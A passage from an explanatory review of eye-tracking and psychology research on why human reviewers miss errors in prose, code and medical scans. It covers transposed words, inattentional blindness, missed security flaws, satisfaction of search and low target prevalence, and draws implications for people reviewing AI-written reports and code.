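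Mirault and colleagues argued that people recognise several words at once. The reader might identify "cat" before "was" and, since neither word is firmly tied to a position, put them in the order that makes sense. On this view, the reader never perceives the wrong order and so doesn't correct it.

*Using eye tracking to investigate failure to notice word transpositions in reading* (Huang and Staub, 2021) tested this in more natural reading by making participants start at the left of each sentence. In the first of two experiments, 50 students missed 13.3% of the swaps and wrongly rejected 6.7% of the correct sentences. The miss rate across both experiments was about 14%. Readers missed more swaps when both words were short, which fits a model in which readers recognise words in parallel and use word length to work out where each one belongs. The model also predicts more misses when the second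 swapped word is very common, such as "my", but there was no reliable effect of this kind. As with the repeated "the", a swap disrupted eye movements only when the reader noticed it.

Parallel reading, in which people recognise the next word while still looking at the current one, has broader problems. Most carefully controlled experiments don't find that a rare next word lengthens the current fixation, as it should if people read this way. When researchers flash two words briefly and ask about both, people perform as if they had processed only one. Parallel reading also doesn't obviously explain why people miss a doubled "the" much more often than a doubled noun, or why they miss an omitted word.

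The most direct evidence comes from *The transposed-word effect does not require parallel word processing* (Huang and Staub, 2022). Huang and Staub showed readers one word at a time, for 250 milliseconds each, and readers still failed to notice when words were swapped. People can therefore miss swapped words without reading several words at once, although doing so could add to the problem on an ordinary page.

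People may also miss errors because their minds wander. In 2012 Schad and colleagues recorded eye movements while people read stories containing planted errors. People normally spend longer on rare words than on common ones. This difference was smaller on the words just before an error that the reader missed, which suggests that the reader had already stopped paying full attention.

The errors in that study, such as two words swapped from opposite ends of a sentence, were so glaring that an attentive reader would be unlikely to miss them. Wandering attention is a much weaker explanation for a missed "the" in a single short sentence followed by a question. Huang and Staub found that people were not reading unusually fast when they missed an error, and seemed to be reading normally.

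Both explanations could be right for different errors. A reader can miss a small, easily corrected slip even while paying attention, and can miss almost any error after losing concentration. Single-sentence experiments probably understate how much lost concentration affects someone checking a fifty-page report. They also can't show whether finding one error makes a reader more likely to miss the next, because each sentence contained at most one.

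### Looking for one kind of error

People read differently when they are looking for errors, and the difference depends on which errors they expect. In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) had two groups of 48 people read sentences first for meaning and then to find spelling errors. One group looked for misspellings that weren't words, such as "trcak" for "track". The other looked for misspellings that formed other real words, such as "trial" for "trail". During the checking stage, a third of the sentences contained an error.

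The group checking for misspellings caught 89% of them, while the group checking for wrong words caught 81%. The wrong-word group also raised slightly more false alarms, so it was worse at telling faulty sentences from sound ones (d′ of 2.53 against 3.05). Checking for wrong words was also much slower. In one set of sentences, the time people spent on a common word rose by about 45% when they were checking for wrong words, but by only about 7% for misspellings.

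Schotter and colleagues then looked at sentences without errors. They measured how much longer people spent on rare words than on common ones, and on unpredictable words than on predictable ones.

| Extra time on the harder word | Reading for meaning | Checking for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words, misspelling group | 16 ms | 51 ms |
| Unpredictable words, misspelling group | 22 ms | 17 ms |
| Rare words, wrong-word group | 8 ms | 63 ms |
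| Unpredictable words, wrong-word group | 21 ms | 75 ms |

Both groups became more sensitive to rare words when they checked, presumably because the spelling of an unfamiliar word takes longer to confirm. Only the people looking for wrong words became more sensitive to unpredictable words. This increase was significant only in the total time they spent on a word, including rereading, and not in the time of the first look. They seem to have recognised the word as usual and then gone back to consider whether it belonged.

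Expectation can cause proofreading mistakes, but it also helps proofreaders find errors. A reader can only find the error in "on the trial behind the high school" by expecting a different word. This works when the wrong word is surprising, but it should work much less well when the wrong word is about as predictable as the correct one.

Checking a text for spelling errors also seems to take attention away from its meaning. Strukelj and Niehorster gave 60 people pages of 146 words with instructions to read normally, read thoroughly, skim or check the spelling. People checking the spelling read more slowly and skipped fewer words than in normal reading, but they understood less. Reading thoroughly also took longer than normal reading, but it improved comprehension. The pages contained no spelling errors, so the study didn't measure how many errors each approach would catch. The results suggest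 that looking for typos is a poor substitute for working out whether a report makes sense.

### Professional editors and familiar text

Most of these participants were students, and professional editors may read differently. Editing Research, a website that summarises studies for editors, describes a 2017 experiment by Melanie Ann Law and Haidee Kruger. Half of its participants had at least ten years of editing experience, and the other half worked with text in other jobs. Everyone read two texts that each contained six errors. They read one for comprehension and the other in preparation for editing.

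The editors made shorter fixations than the others for both purposes, and the gap was larger when participants were preparing to edit. The editors' fixations lengthened only slightly between the two tasks. Law and Kruger conclude that the tasks are not very different for an editor. Experienced editors may always be checking to some extent, or they may have practised checking so much that it takes them little extra effort. A stronger claim on the website is that editors process errors more quickly. That may be true, but short fixations alone don't show that someone finds more errors. In the radiology studies, some experts looked quickly and still missed a lot.

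Many writers believe they can't proofread their own work because they see what they meant to write. An experiment published in 1993 tested this. Students spent half an hour writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, they looked for errors in their own essay, in another student's essay that they had first read in an error-free version, or in one that was new to them. The errors included wrong words, such as "student like" for "student life". Compared with unfamiliar essays, the students found fewer errors in their own essays but more in the essays they had previously read.

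*Proofreading familiar text* (Levy and Begin, 1984) also supports the benefit of reading someone else's text beforehand. People found spelling errors faster and more accurately in familiar passages. Levy and Begin attribute this to more efficient processing, and they found no sign that people were neglecting the letters or the meaning. Knowing what a passage should contain can therefore make departures from it easier to see.

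It is less clear that writing the text yourself does any harm. The 1993 researchers ran a second experiment with a two-week gap between writing and checking, and concluded that the problem was probably extreme familiarity and had little to do with authorship. In 2022, Burgoyne and colleagues found no reliable disadvantage in checking one's own text. The effect may be small, or it may appear only when the text is very fresh in the writer's mind. Either way, there is little reason to assume that people will be good at checking an AI-written report just because they didn't write it. Someone who has just given an AI system detailed instructions also has a strong idea of what the report should contain, although none of these experiments tested that situation.

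### Expectation in code

Programmers know many standard pieces of code by heart, so they might also read the version they remember instead of the one on the screen. Chitalkina, Bednarik and colleagues (2020), in *When you ignore what you see*, looked for signs of this in the eye movements of one experienced programmer. *Expectation incongruence in music and code reading* (Chitalkina, 2021) gives a fuller account of the study.

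The participant taught programming and had programmed for more than ten years. He read 14 versions of bubble sort, a well-known method of sorting a list by repeatedly comparing neighbouring items and swapping them if they are out of order. The researchers wrote the versions in pseudocode, which resembles a program but isn't tied to a particular language. Seven contained a small change that altered the result. He had one minute to read each version and then chose its output from four options. He talked as he worked, so the researchers could tell when he had mistaken an altered version for the original.

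They compared two altered versions that he read correctly and two that he took for the original. In every case, he spent longer on the altered line than on the matching line of the original, even when he missed the change. They had expected his eye movements in those cases to match those on the original code.

| | Time on altered line | Time on matching original line |
|---|---|---|
| Change noticed | 1.28 s | 0.31 s |
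| Change noticed | 0.33 s | 0.30 s |
| Change missed | 0.89 s | 0.23 s |
| Change missed | 1.44 s | 0.76 s |

Chitalkina suggests that he may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to find it. If so, missed errors in code might affect how long people look, even though a missed "the" does not. One person and two missed changes are too little evidence to conclude this. The time people spend looking at a line varies a lot between readings, and the altered line he looked at most briefly contained a change he noticed. The difference also largely disappeared when the researchers measured only the altered element instead of the whole line. The eye tracker may not have been precise enough for such a small target, or the effect may never have been very strong.

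Other evidence also suggests that people read code differently from prose. *Reading and understanding code* describes an analysis of existing eye-tracking data from programmers who read short functions and answered a question about the output. In prose, people spend longer on unpredictable words, but in this analysis predictability had no significant effect on reading times. Programmers did look back less often when the code was more predictable. They may still rely on expectations about what a function does, even if they don't anticipate each symbol as they would a word. We therefore can't use the miss rates for a doubled "the" or two swapped words to estimate how often a programmer will miss a wrong comparison sign.

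### Whether fluent AI text hides errors

None of these experiments used AI-written text, so any claim that its fluency hides errors is an inference. If readers correct errors according to how likely they think an error is, pages of clean, plausible prose should make them more likely to trust the next sentence. Gibson and colleagues' result with implausible sentences is consistent with this, since people corrected less when the surrounding material was less sensible. But they varied how plausible the sentences were, and fluent text can still be implausible.

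Fluency could also help a reviewer. In a clear paragraph, the next word is easier to predict, so a word that doesn't fit should stand out more. A reviewer who doesn't have to struggle with bad grammar also has more attention left for the argument. For typos and misplaced words, it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

Errors of content give more reason for concern. Language models produce text by choosing likely continuations, so many of their errors should also seem likely to a reader, such as a plausible date or citation. Training on human approval may add to this by favouring errors that people don't notice. A proofreader finds "trial" for "trail" because the word is surprising in its context. But if a report says that a treatment reduced deaths by 12% when the true figure is 2%, the sentence may contain nothing surprising, and a reader can perceive every word correctly and still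 miss the error. Unless they already know the true figure, they can find the error only by checking the source.

Making the text harder to read is unlikely to solve this. The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) cites experiments by Cushing and Bodner in which reading aloud improved proofreading but a deliberately awkward font did not. Even reading aloud has limits. Huang and Staub describe another experiment in which people reading sentences aloud failed to pronounce both copies of a repeated "the" more than 30% of the time. Reading a false figure aloud also doesn't show the reader that it is false.

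## Missing what one is not looking for

What reviewers find depends heavily on what they are looking for. The proofreading experiments showed that people checking for misspellings read sentences differently from people checking for wrong words. Focusing on a narrow goal can also make people miss unexpected things in full view, even large ones that are out of place. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

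In the best-known demonstration, *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed 192 people a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla suit or a woman with an open umbrella walked among the players for five seconds. Afterwards, 46% of the viewers said they hadn't noticed her. In half of the videos the people on screen were semi-transparent, which made them harder to see, but a third of those who watched ordinary footage also missed her. The share who noticed her fell from 64% to 45% when the counting task was harder.

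### A gorilla in a lung scan

In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to scroll through five chest CTs and look for lung nodules. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists missed it, and the eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Those 12 looked at it for an average of 547 milliseconds, so it seems unlikely that many of them had studied the gorilla and judged it harmless. All 25 people without medical training who did the same task also missed it.

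The picture was not especially hard to see. Control viewers who knew they were looking for a gorilla were correct 88% of the time.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe rejected satisfaction of search, an effect already known to radiologists in which finding one abnormality makes a reader more likely to miss others, as the reason people missed the gorilla. Satisfaction of search usually concerns a second target of a kind the reader is still supposed to be looking for, and nobody was looking for gorillas. Stopping the search early also can't explain why 12 people missed the gorilla after their eyes had reached it.

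Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, raise a smaller problem with the gorilla study. Its researchers asked the radiologists three increasingly specific questions about what they had noticed, but did not state which answers counted as noticing. A different criterion could change the figure of 20 a little, though probably not enough to change the result.

### A tumour instead of a gorilla

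A more common objection is that radiologists have no reason to look for gorillas. Diagnostic Imaging's *Addressing the Invisible Gorilla Enigma* (2013) argued that missing one is different from missing a radiological finding, because radiologists focus their skills on the task and ignore unrelated information. On this view, the experiment shows only that experts are good at ignoring what is irrelevant.

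*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) answered the objection by using a real scan with real disease. Fifty radiologists, about half of them still in training, were asked to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 millimetres on seven chest CTs. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and enlarged lymph nodes, which can be a sign that cancer has spread. The mass appeared on 17 of the 66 slices. Thirty-three radiologists (66%) failed to report the mass, and 15 (30%) failed to report the lymph nodes.

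The researchers then gave the same scan, together with a normal one, to 30 other radiologists. Instead of searching for nodules, this group ticked the abnormalities they could see from a list that included a breast mass and enlarged lymph nodes. Only one missed the mass and three missed the lymph nodes, and nobody reported either in the normal scan. The abnormalities were easy to see for most radiologists who had them in mind. But this group had a broader task and also saw the words "breast mass" on the screen, so we can't tell how well radiologists would do with a broad instruction alone.

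Routine practice shows a similar gap. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients.

Williams and colleagues also compared the radiologists who noticed the breast mass with those who missed it.

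| Average | Noticed the mass (17) | Missed the mass (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 12.8 | 12.1 |
| Chest CTs read per week | 55 | 33 |
| Lung nodules found | 60% | 58% |
| Share of the scan searched | 49% | 44% |
| Time spent on the scan | 145 s | 122 s |
| Time spent looking at the mass | 2.3 s | 0.5 s |

Williams and colleagues conclude that expertise does not protect against inattentional blindness. They found moderate evidence that the radiologists who noticed the mass and those who missed it did not differ in years of experience or skill at finding nodules. The data were about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Chest imaging specialists did no better than other radiologists. The evidence on weekly workload, thoroughness and speed was inconclusive. The radiologists who noticed the mass read more scans per week and searched slightly more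 of this one, and a larger sample might confirm these differences.

The last row of the table is hard to interpret. People who notice a tumour will look at it for longer, so the extra time may be a result of noticing it. Among those who missed it, the times varied so much around the half-second average that a few people must have looked for a while and many hardly at all. The mass was outside the chest wall, where nobody would expect a lung nodule, while the lymph nodes were inside it. Many of the misses were therefore probably search misses. A narrow task can keep people from looking at part of the material, as well as from noticing what they do look at.

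The result comes from a single scan, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. Hults and colleagues also doubt that the study was a pure test of inattentional blindness, because radiologists know to report any serious finding and may always keep some attention free for such findings. That doubt is fair as a matter of definition, but it makes the result more worrying, because two thirds of the radiologists missed the mass despite that habit.

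Hults and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists read abdominal scans after learning whether the patients were liver or kidney donors. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but found abnormalities about as often in the other one. They had been asked to report anything that concerned them, so knowing the reason for a scan may do little harm if the instructions stay broad.

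### How a search goal filters what people notice

Inattentional blindness is selective. In the basketball experiment, 58% of the people counting passes by the team in black noticed the gorilla, which was also black, compared with 27% of those counting passes by the team in white. Which team people watched made little difference to whether they noticed the woman with the umbrella, who matched neither team.

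Psychologists explain this with an attentional set, the collection of features a person is prepared to notice during a task. People tend to notice things that share those features and filter out things that don't. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, measured an even larger effect. Participants counted how often either the black or the white squares bounced off the edges of a box on the screen, and an unexpected black or white shape then drifted past for five seconds. The shape was missed by 29% of participants when it was the same colour as the squares they were tracking, and by 87% when it was the other colour.

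These results don't show whether people notice objects that resemble the target or filter out objects that resemble what they are ignoring. In a display with only black and white objects, both explanations predict the same result. Under either one, a radiologist looking for small, pale dots should be more likely to notice another pale spot than a large dark shape.

The set can apply to meaning as well as appearance. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to notice an unexpected object from the same category as their targets, even when the two looked different. This matters for code and written reports, where errors have no characteristic colour or shape. This effect might also explain why more radiologists noticed the breast mass (34%) than the gorilla (17%), although the two studies used different scans and participants.

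Expertise seems to help a little in some settings. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, a 2023 paper, cites a study in which skilled basketball players noticed the gorilla in the video more often than novices did. Hults and colleagues describe a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. This may be because the main task takes less effort for an expert, which leaves more attention for everything else, as the easier counting task did in the basketball experiment.

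The medical evidence that expertise helps is weaker. Four of the 24 radiologists noticed the gorilla and none of the 25 novices did, but even if expertise made no difference, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all four people who noticed it were radiologists. In a much larger survey, 699 anaesthetists looked at a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart. Only 34 (4.9%) mentioned it, and those with more than 15 years of experience did no better than those with fewer than six. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* even argues that expertise can make inattentional blindness worse.

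General mental ability doesn't seem to matter much either. Hults and colleagues report that a meta-analysis of 74 samples found little link between noticing unexpected objects and the usual tests of attention, memory or reasoning, so an organisation probably can't solve the problem by choosing sharper reviewers. Hults and colleagues suggest adding a second reviewer with a different goal, who would be looking for the item the first reviewer doesn't expect.

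### Whether people see more than they report

All of these studies count people as having missed something if they say they didn't notice it. But some people may say this because they are unsure, or because they don't want to seem distracted from their task. Nartker and colleagues tested this possibility in five experiments with more than 25,000 participants.

In the first experiment, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and a red line appeared beside it for a fifth of a second. Of 374 participants, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told these 107 about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those, 64% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

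In the largest experiment, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while participants counted bouncing squares. Those who said they hadn't noticed the shape still guessed its colour and form slightly better than chance. Their discriminability was 0.12 for colour and 0.23 for form, equivalent to about 52% and 55% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer. They did no better than chance at guessing which side it had been on.

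Nartker and colleagues also asked people who were shown no extra shape whether they had noticed something. In this experiment, 7% of them said they had, compared with 71% of the people who were shown one. These rates give a decision criterion of 0.45, which means that people were reluctant to say yes.

The journal eLife published the paper with its reviews, and both reviewers thought the conclusions went too far. One pointed out that 68 of the 107 people in the first experiment had chosen the correct side and 39 the wrong one. If guesses split evenly, about 39 of the correct answers were luck, and only 29 people had any real information. Counting those 29 as having noticed would lower the rate of blindness from 29% to 21%. The same calculation for the other experiments lowered the rates by about one to eight percentage points, so most of the blindness remained.

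The other reviewer objected that many well-known studies already ask more than one question. Simons and Chabris, for example, asked four, ending with whether the viewer had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. Only one person who had said no to the first question said yes to a later one. The reviewer also asked what it would mean to say that a radiologist who denied noticing the gorilla, but could guess which lung it was in, had seen it.

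Nartker and colleagues reply that awareness comes in degrees, so it is a mistake to sort people into those who saw the object and those who didn't. They say their main claim is only that people keep some information about things they deny noticing, and they describe as tentative their further claim that this information is conscious. The data support the main claim well, but most of the effects were very small, so they don't show that people had a usable impression of the object.

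A 52% chance of guessing the colour of a missed object does not help someone checking work. The reluctance to report may matter more. The anaesthetists in the X-ray survey were asked only whether they had any comments on the final case, so some may have seen the gorilla and said nothing. Of the 17 radiologists who said that the scan showed breast cancer, two had just denied noticing any other medically relevant finding. They may have been guessing when they changed their answer, or a specific question may have prompted them to report something they had half-noticed.

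### Security flaws in code

A program with a security flaw often works normally for ordinary users, so a programmer checking whether it works may miss the flaw. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 146 people, most of them professional software developers. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers said the study was about code review and did not mention security.

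Every version of the code contained one ordinary bug and one security flaw. The security flaw in each version came from failing to check what a user types in. In one version, the program inserted an employee's ID directly into a database command, so an attacker could type in text that changed the command. This well-known attack is called SQL injection. In the other version, employees could buy extra days of holiday, but the program didn't reject negative numbers, so anyone who entered minus five days would receive money instead of paying it.

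After the first review, the researchers told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited those who hadn't found it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found the flaw in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

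In the study by Braz and colleagues, the share of developers who found the flaw with the familiar attack was about three times the share who found the other flaw. The paper reports that they were seven times more likely to find it, but that figure is a ratio of odds. A threefold difference is very large for two flaws that need the same kind of fix. Reviewers could recognise the pattern of the familiar attack, but to find the other flaw they had to imagine somebody typing in a negative number.

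The warning also worked better for the familiar flaw. It helped 46% of the people who had missed the SQL injection, but only 13% of those who had missed the negative number. Of the 146 participants, 60 never found the flaw, even though they knew the 140 lines contained one.

The participants' own explanations suggest two problems: misdirected attention and missing knowledge. Most of those who found the SQL injection on the second attempt said they had needed a reminder to think about security. One had been looking mainly for good programming practice. Those who never found the negative-number flaw most often blamed a lack of attention or said they had concentrated on other aspects of the code. Eight had found the ordinary bug and taken it for the vulnerability, and six said they lacked the knowledge or experience. A reminder can redirect attention but can't supply missing knowledge. These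 explanations are only rough evidence, because people gave them after the researchers had shown them the answer.

Two other results resemble those from the lung scans. About half of the participants found the ordinary bug, but finding it had no significant connection with finding the security flaw, just as skill with nodules did not predict who would notice the breast mass. Years of professional experience didn't predict who would find the security flaw either, but how often people reviewed code and whether they usually thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own did. Nobody who looked again after the warning reported the ordinary bug for the first time. They may have been too focused on security to notice it, or noticed it and thought it irrelevant to the task.

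Braz and colleagues did not track eye movements, so we don't know how many reviewers read the faulty line. Their experiment also does not strictly meet the definition of inattentional blindness, because code reviewers are already looking for faults and a security flaw is one kind of fault. No group took a second look without a warning, so some of the 20 people who found the flaw after being warned might have found it on a second look anyway.

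### Checking only that AI-written code works

None of these experiments involved AI output, but they suggest that a reviewer told only to check that AI-written code works will attend only to what bears on that question, such as whether the function returns the right result for a typical input. In the holiday program, a reviewer who tried buying three days would see the correct price and have no reason to think about minus three. The same should apply to other problems that don't stop the program from running, such as a password written into the code or a change to a file that wasn't part of the request. We should expect reviewers to miss many of these even when they read every line.

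The reviewer's approval is therefore evidence about the question the reviewer had in mind, and only weak evidence about security or anything else. Drew makes a similar point about radiology in the University of Utah's *Missing the radiological forest for the trees*, saying that a count of missed abnormalities leaves out what the radiologists were looking for.

Withholding the purpose of a review would not help. Williams and colleagues note that radiologists detect relevant abnormalities better when they know the patient's history, and a programmer who doesn't know what the code is for can hardly judge whether it is correct. Asking reviewers to look for anything wrong may not be enough either. Participants in the holiday experiment could report any problem, and 80 of the 146 missed the flaw in their first review.

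Reviewers do better when told which problem to look for, as the radiologists with the list did, but mainly at finding that problem. In 2010 Simons made a sequel to the basketball video for people who already expected a gorilla. Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?* reports that viewers watched for it so intently that they missed other unexpected events. Reviewers using a security checklist could likewise miss a kind of AI mistake that isn't on it.

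The warning in the holiday experiment was also true every time, so participants knew there was a flaw to find and could keep searching until they found it. A programmer who sees the same reminder on every change has much less reason to keep looking, because most changes contain no serious flaw.

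## Stopping early and rare errors

Reviewers usually can't tell whether they have found every error, so they have to decide when to stop looking. They are more likely to miss an error when they have already found another one, and when errors are rare.

### Missing the second error

Radiologists have known since the 1960s that they tend to miss further abnormalities after finding one. They called this satisfaction of search because they assumed that a radiologist who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. Adamo and colleagues report that satisfaction of search can account for up to a third of some kinds of radiological error.

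In the 1990s Kevin Berbaum's research group developed what became the standard test. The researchers take an X-ray with a real abnormality and add an artificial lung nodule to a copy of it. If radiologists detect the original abnormality less well in the copy, the nodule must be responsible, because nothing else has changed.

These tests confirmed the effect but not the explanation. Berbaum's group found that radiologists spent about as long on images with several abnormalities as on images with one. In 1995 Samuel and colleagues found that radiologists spent less time on images with several. But their study allowed only 30 seconds per X-ray, and the readers ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, so we can't tell when they would have chosen to stop.

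Gaze recordings are also evidence against early stopping as the explanation for misses in radiology, because the radiologists studied mostly kept searching but failed to recognise what they looked at. The readers in Samuel's study had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, whereas readers who stopped too soon would often not have looked at the second abnormality. Recognition misses increased when an image had more than one abnormality. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, Berbaum's group reported in 1998 that misses with no dwell time were rare.

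Psychologists have proposed two other explanations. One is that finding a target prepares people to find more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 possible targets, people missed the second target less often when it resembled the first, and least often when the two were identical. But they still missed some identical targets, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The other is that a target, once found, uses up attention and working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. People found more second targets when experimenters removed the first from the screen as soon as they found it. They also tended to miss a second target if their eyes landed on it within about half a second of the first.

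Early stopping probably contributes somewhat to missed second targets in simple laboratory searches. People rarely stop right after finding the first target, but those who search for less time afterwards miss more second targets. People who expect another target search longer.

Some early laboratory experiments exaggerated the effect. People usually find the easier of two targets first, so the remaining targets are harder than average, and people would miss more of them even if the first find had no influence. Adamo and colleagues analysed one set of data in several ways and found that the effect shrinks but does not disappear when the analysis corrects for this difference in difficulty.

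### Typos in paragraphs and word lists

*Eye Movements Reveal Satisfaction of Search Effects in Proofreading* (2019) describes two experiments that tested whether people who find one error miss others because they stop searching early or because the first error uses up working memory. In the first experiment, participants looked for typos in paragraphs. In the second, they checked lists of words arranged in a straight line or scattered across the screen. Some typos were easy to spot, such as "carpeb" for "carpet", and others were hard, such as "mitsake" for "mistake". Participants were more likely to miss a hard typo after finding an easy one.

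If the first typo had only used up working memory, people should have kept searching just as thoroughly but had more trouble with the second. The results better fit early stopping, where people search less because they are satisfied with what they have found. After finding the easy typo, participants responded sooner, spent less time looking at the hard one and returned to it less often. Gloskey's undergraduate thesis, *Visual Search Array Structure and Satisfaction of Search Errors* (2018), found that the layout of the word list made no difference, so reading the words in order did not protect people.

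These participants had often looked at the second typo, but too briefly. A reader can therefore keep reading after they have stopped checking carefully, and this would be hard for anyone else to notice.

Finding an error in an AI-written report might instead prompt a reviewer to keep looking, because one invented citation is a good reason to suspect the others. People who expect a second target search for longer, so a reviewer who treats the first error as a warning may do better than one who feels their job is done. The typo experiments don't test this, because one misspelling in a list of unrelated words is little reason to expect more.

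### When targets are rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner varied how often a search display contained a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this prevalence effect in searches for letters, weapons in luggage, road hazards and skin lesions.

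Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether this effect also occurs in specialists doing their real job. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal screening work of 14 breast imaging radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of patients with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. Each mammogram went to only one of the 14. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

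| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| Discriminability (d′), calculated from these rates | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion (c), calculated from these rates | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic were visible. All six laboratory readers found the same seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader.

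The two settings differed in more than prevalence. A false alarm in the laboratory would not bring a healthy woman back for more tests, so the radiologists may have felt freer to report doubtful cases. Evans and colleagues reply that people should be more motivated with real patients, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. Both points are reasonable, and an experiment that varied only prevalence is probably impossible. Radiologists would notice if half of their clinic patients had cancer, and a laboratory version with 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal scans.

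### What an ideal reviewer would do

Reporting fewer doubtful cases when errors are rare can be a sensible response. Suppose that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is faulty. For sound items the evidence follows a normal curve, and for faulty items it follows the same curve moved up by d′. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report an item only if it is more likely to be faulty than sound. The criterion that achieves this is

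c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of items that are faulty. The reviewer's sensitivity is then Φ(d′/2 − c), where Φ is the reverse of the function z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion.

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the calculation gives:

- With errors in 50% of items, c = ln(1)/2 = 0, and sensitivity is Φ(1), or 84%.
- With errors in 2% of items, c = ln(49)/2 = 1.95, and sensitivity is Φ(−0.95), or 17%.

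The reviewer is just as good at telling faulty items from sound ones in both cases. Among 1,000 functions, 20 of them faulty, this reviewer would find about three of the faulty ones and raise about two false alarms. If they had kept the criterion at zero, they would have found 17 but raised 156 false alarms.

This assumes that a missed error is no worse than a false alarm, which is seldom true. If a miss is K times as costly, the formula becomes

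c = ln[(1 − p) / (pK)] / d′

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Criterion | Errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.95 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 times | 0.79 | 12 | 36 |
| 49 times | 0 | 17 | 156 |

Real reviewers shift their criterion much less than the formula's optimum. The mammography readers' criterion differed by 0.44 between the laboratory and the clinic. With a d′ of about 1.6, an ideal observer's criterion would have differed by nearly 3. The great harm of missing a cancer could explain the gap only if the radiologists weighed misses against false alarms differently in the two settings, because a fixed weighting moves the criterion by the same amount at every prevalence.

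### A stricter criterion or an earlier stop

Reviewers could also stop sooner when errors are rare, before they reach a suspicious line. This differs from using a stricter criterion, where they look at the line but let it pass.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that as targets became rarer, people became both more reluctant to report one and quicker to decide that nothing was there. Their sensitivity (d′) and the time they took to find a target did not change. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that people have two separate thresholds, one for judging each item and one for giving up. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, discuss a third possibility, that people's eyes are drawn less strongly to the features of a rare target.

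*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest summary of the evidence, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and points mainly to the criterion. Low prevalence made the criterion stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and had no significant effect on d′. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. In addition, more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons lacked usable data.

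Early stopping could still matter, because it can look like a stricter criterion when only total hits and false alarms are counted. Someone who examines half as many items has fewer chances to make either. Eye tracking can separate early stopping from a stricter criterion more directly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier recordings in which people often missed rare targets because they never looked at them. When they did look at a rare target, they were also more likely to dismiss it than they were to dismiss a common one.

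The mammography figures also suggest that the criterion was not the only cause. If the radiologists had kept their laboratory d′ of 1.79 and only become stricter, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers at a false-alarm rate of 20%, but they missed 30%. They may have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, although with only 50 cancers, some of the difference could be chance. Other mammography research makes incomplete search plausible. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that radiologists inspect only about half of a mammogram before deciding that it shows no lesion, and that 24% to 36% of misses happen because they did not search the right area.

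Some laboratory misses probably happen because people press the wrong key. A person who has pressed the "absent" key 50 times in a row may press it again before they can stop themselves. People can catch such mistakes if allowed to correct their last answer. A reviewer who approves one change after another with the same button could make similar mistakes.

### Studies that found no loss of accuracy

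Not every study finds that rarity makes people less accurate. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of 25 eye-tracking studies of lung nodules, concludes that radiologists' expectations about prevalence did not affect their diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists took 2.32 seconds longer to make a decision when they expected many abnormalities.

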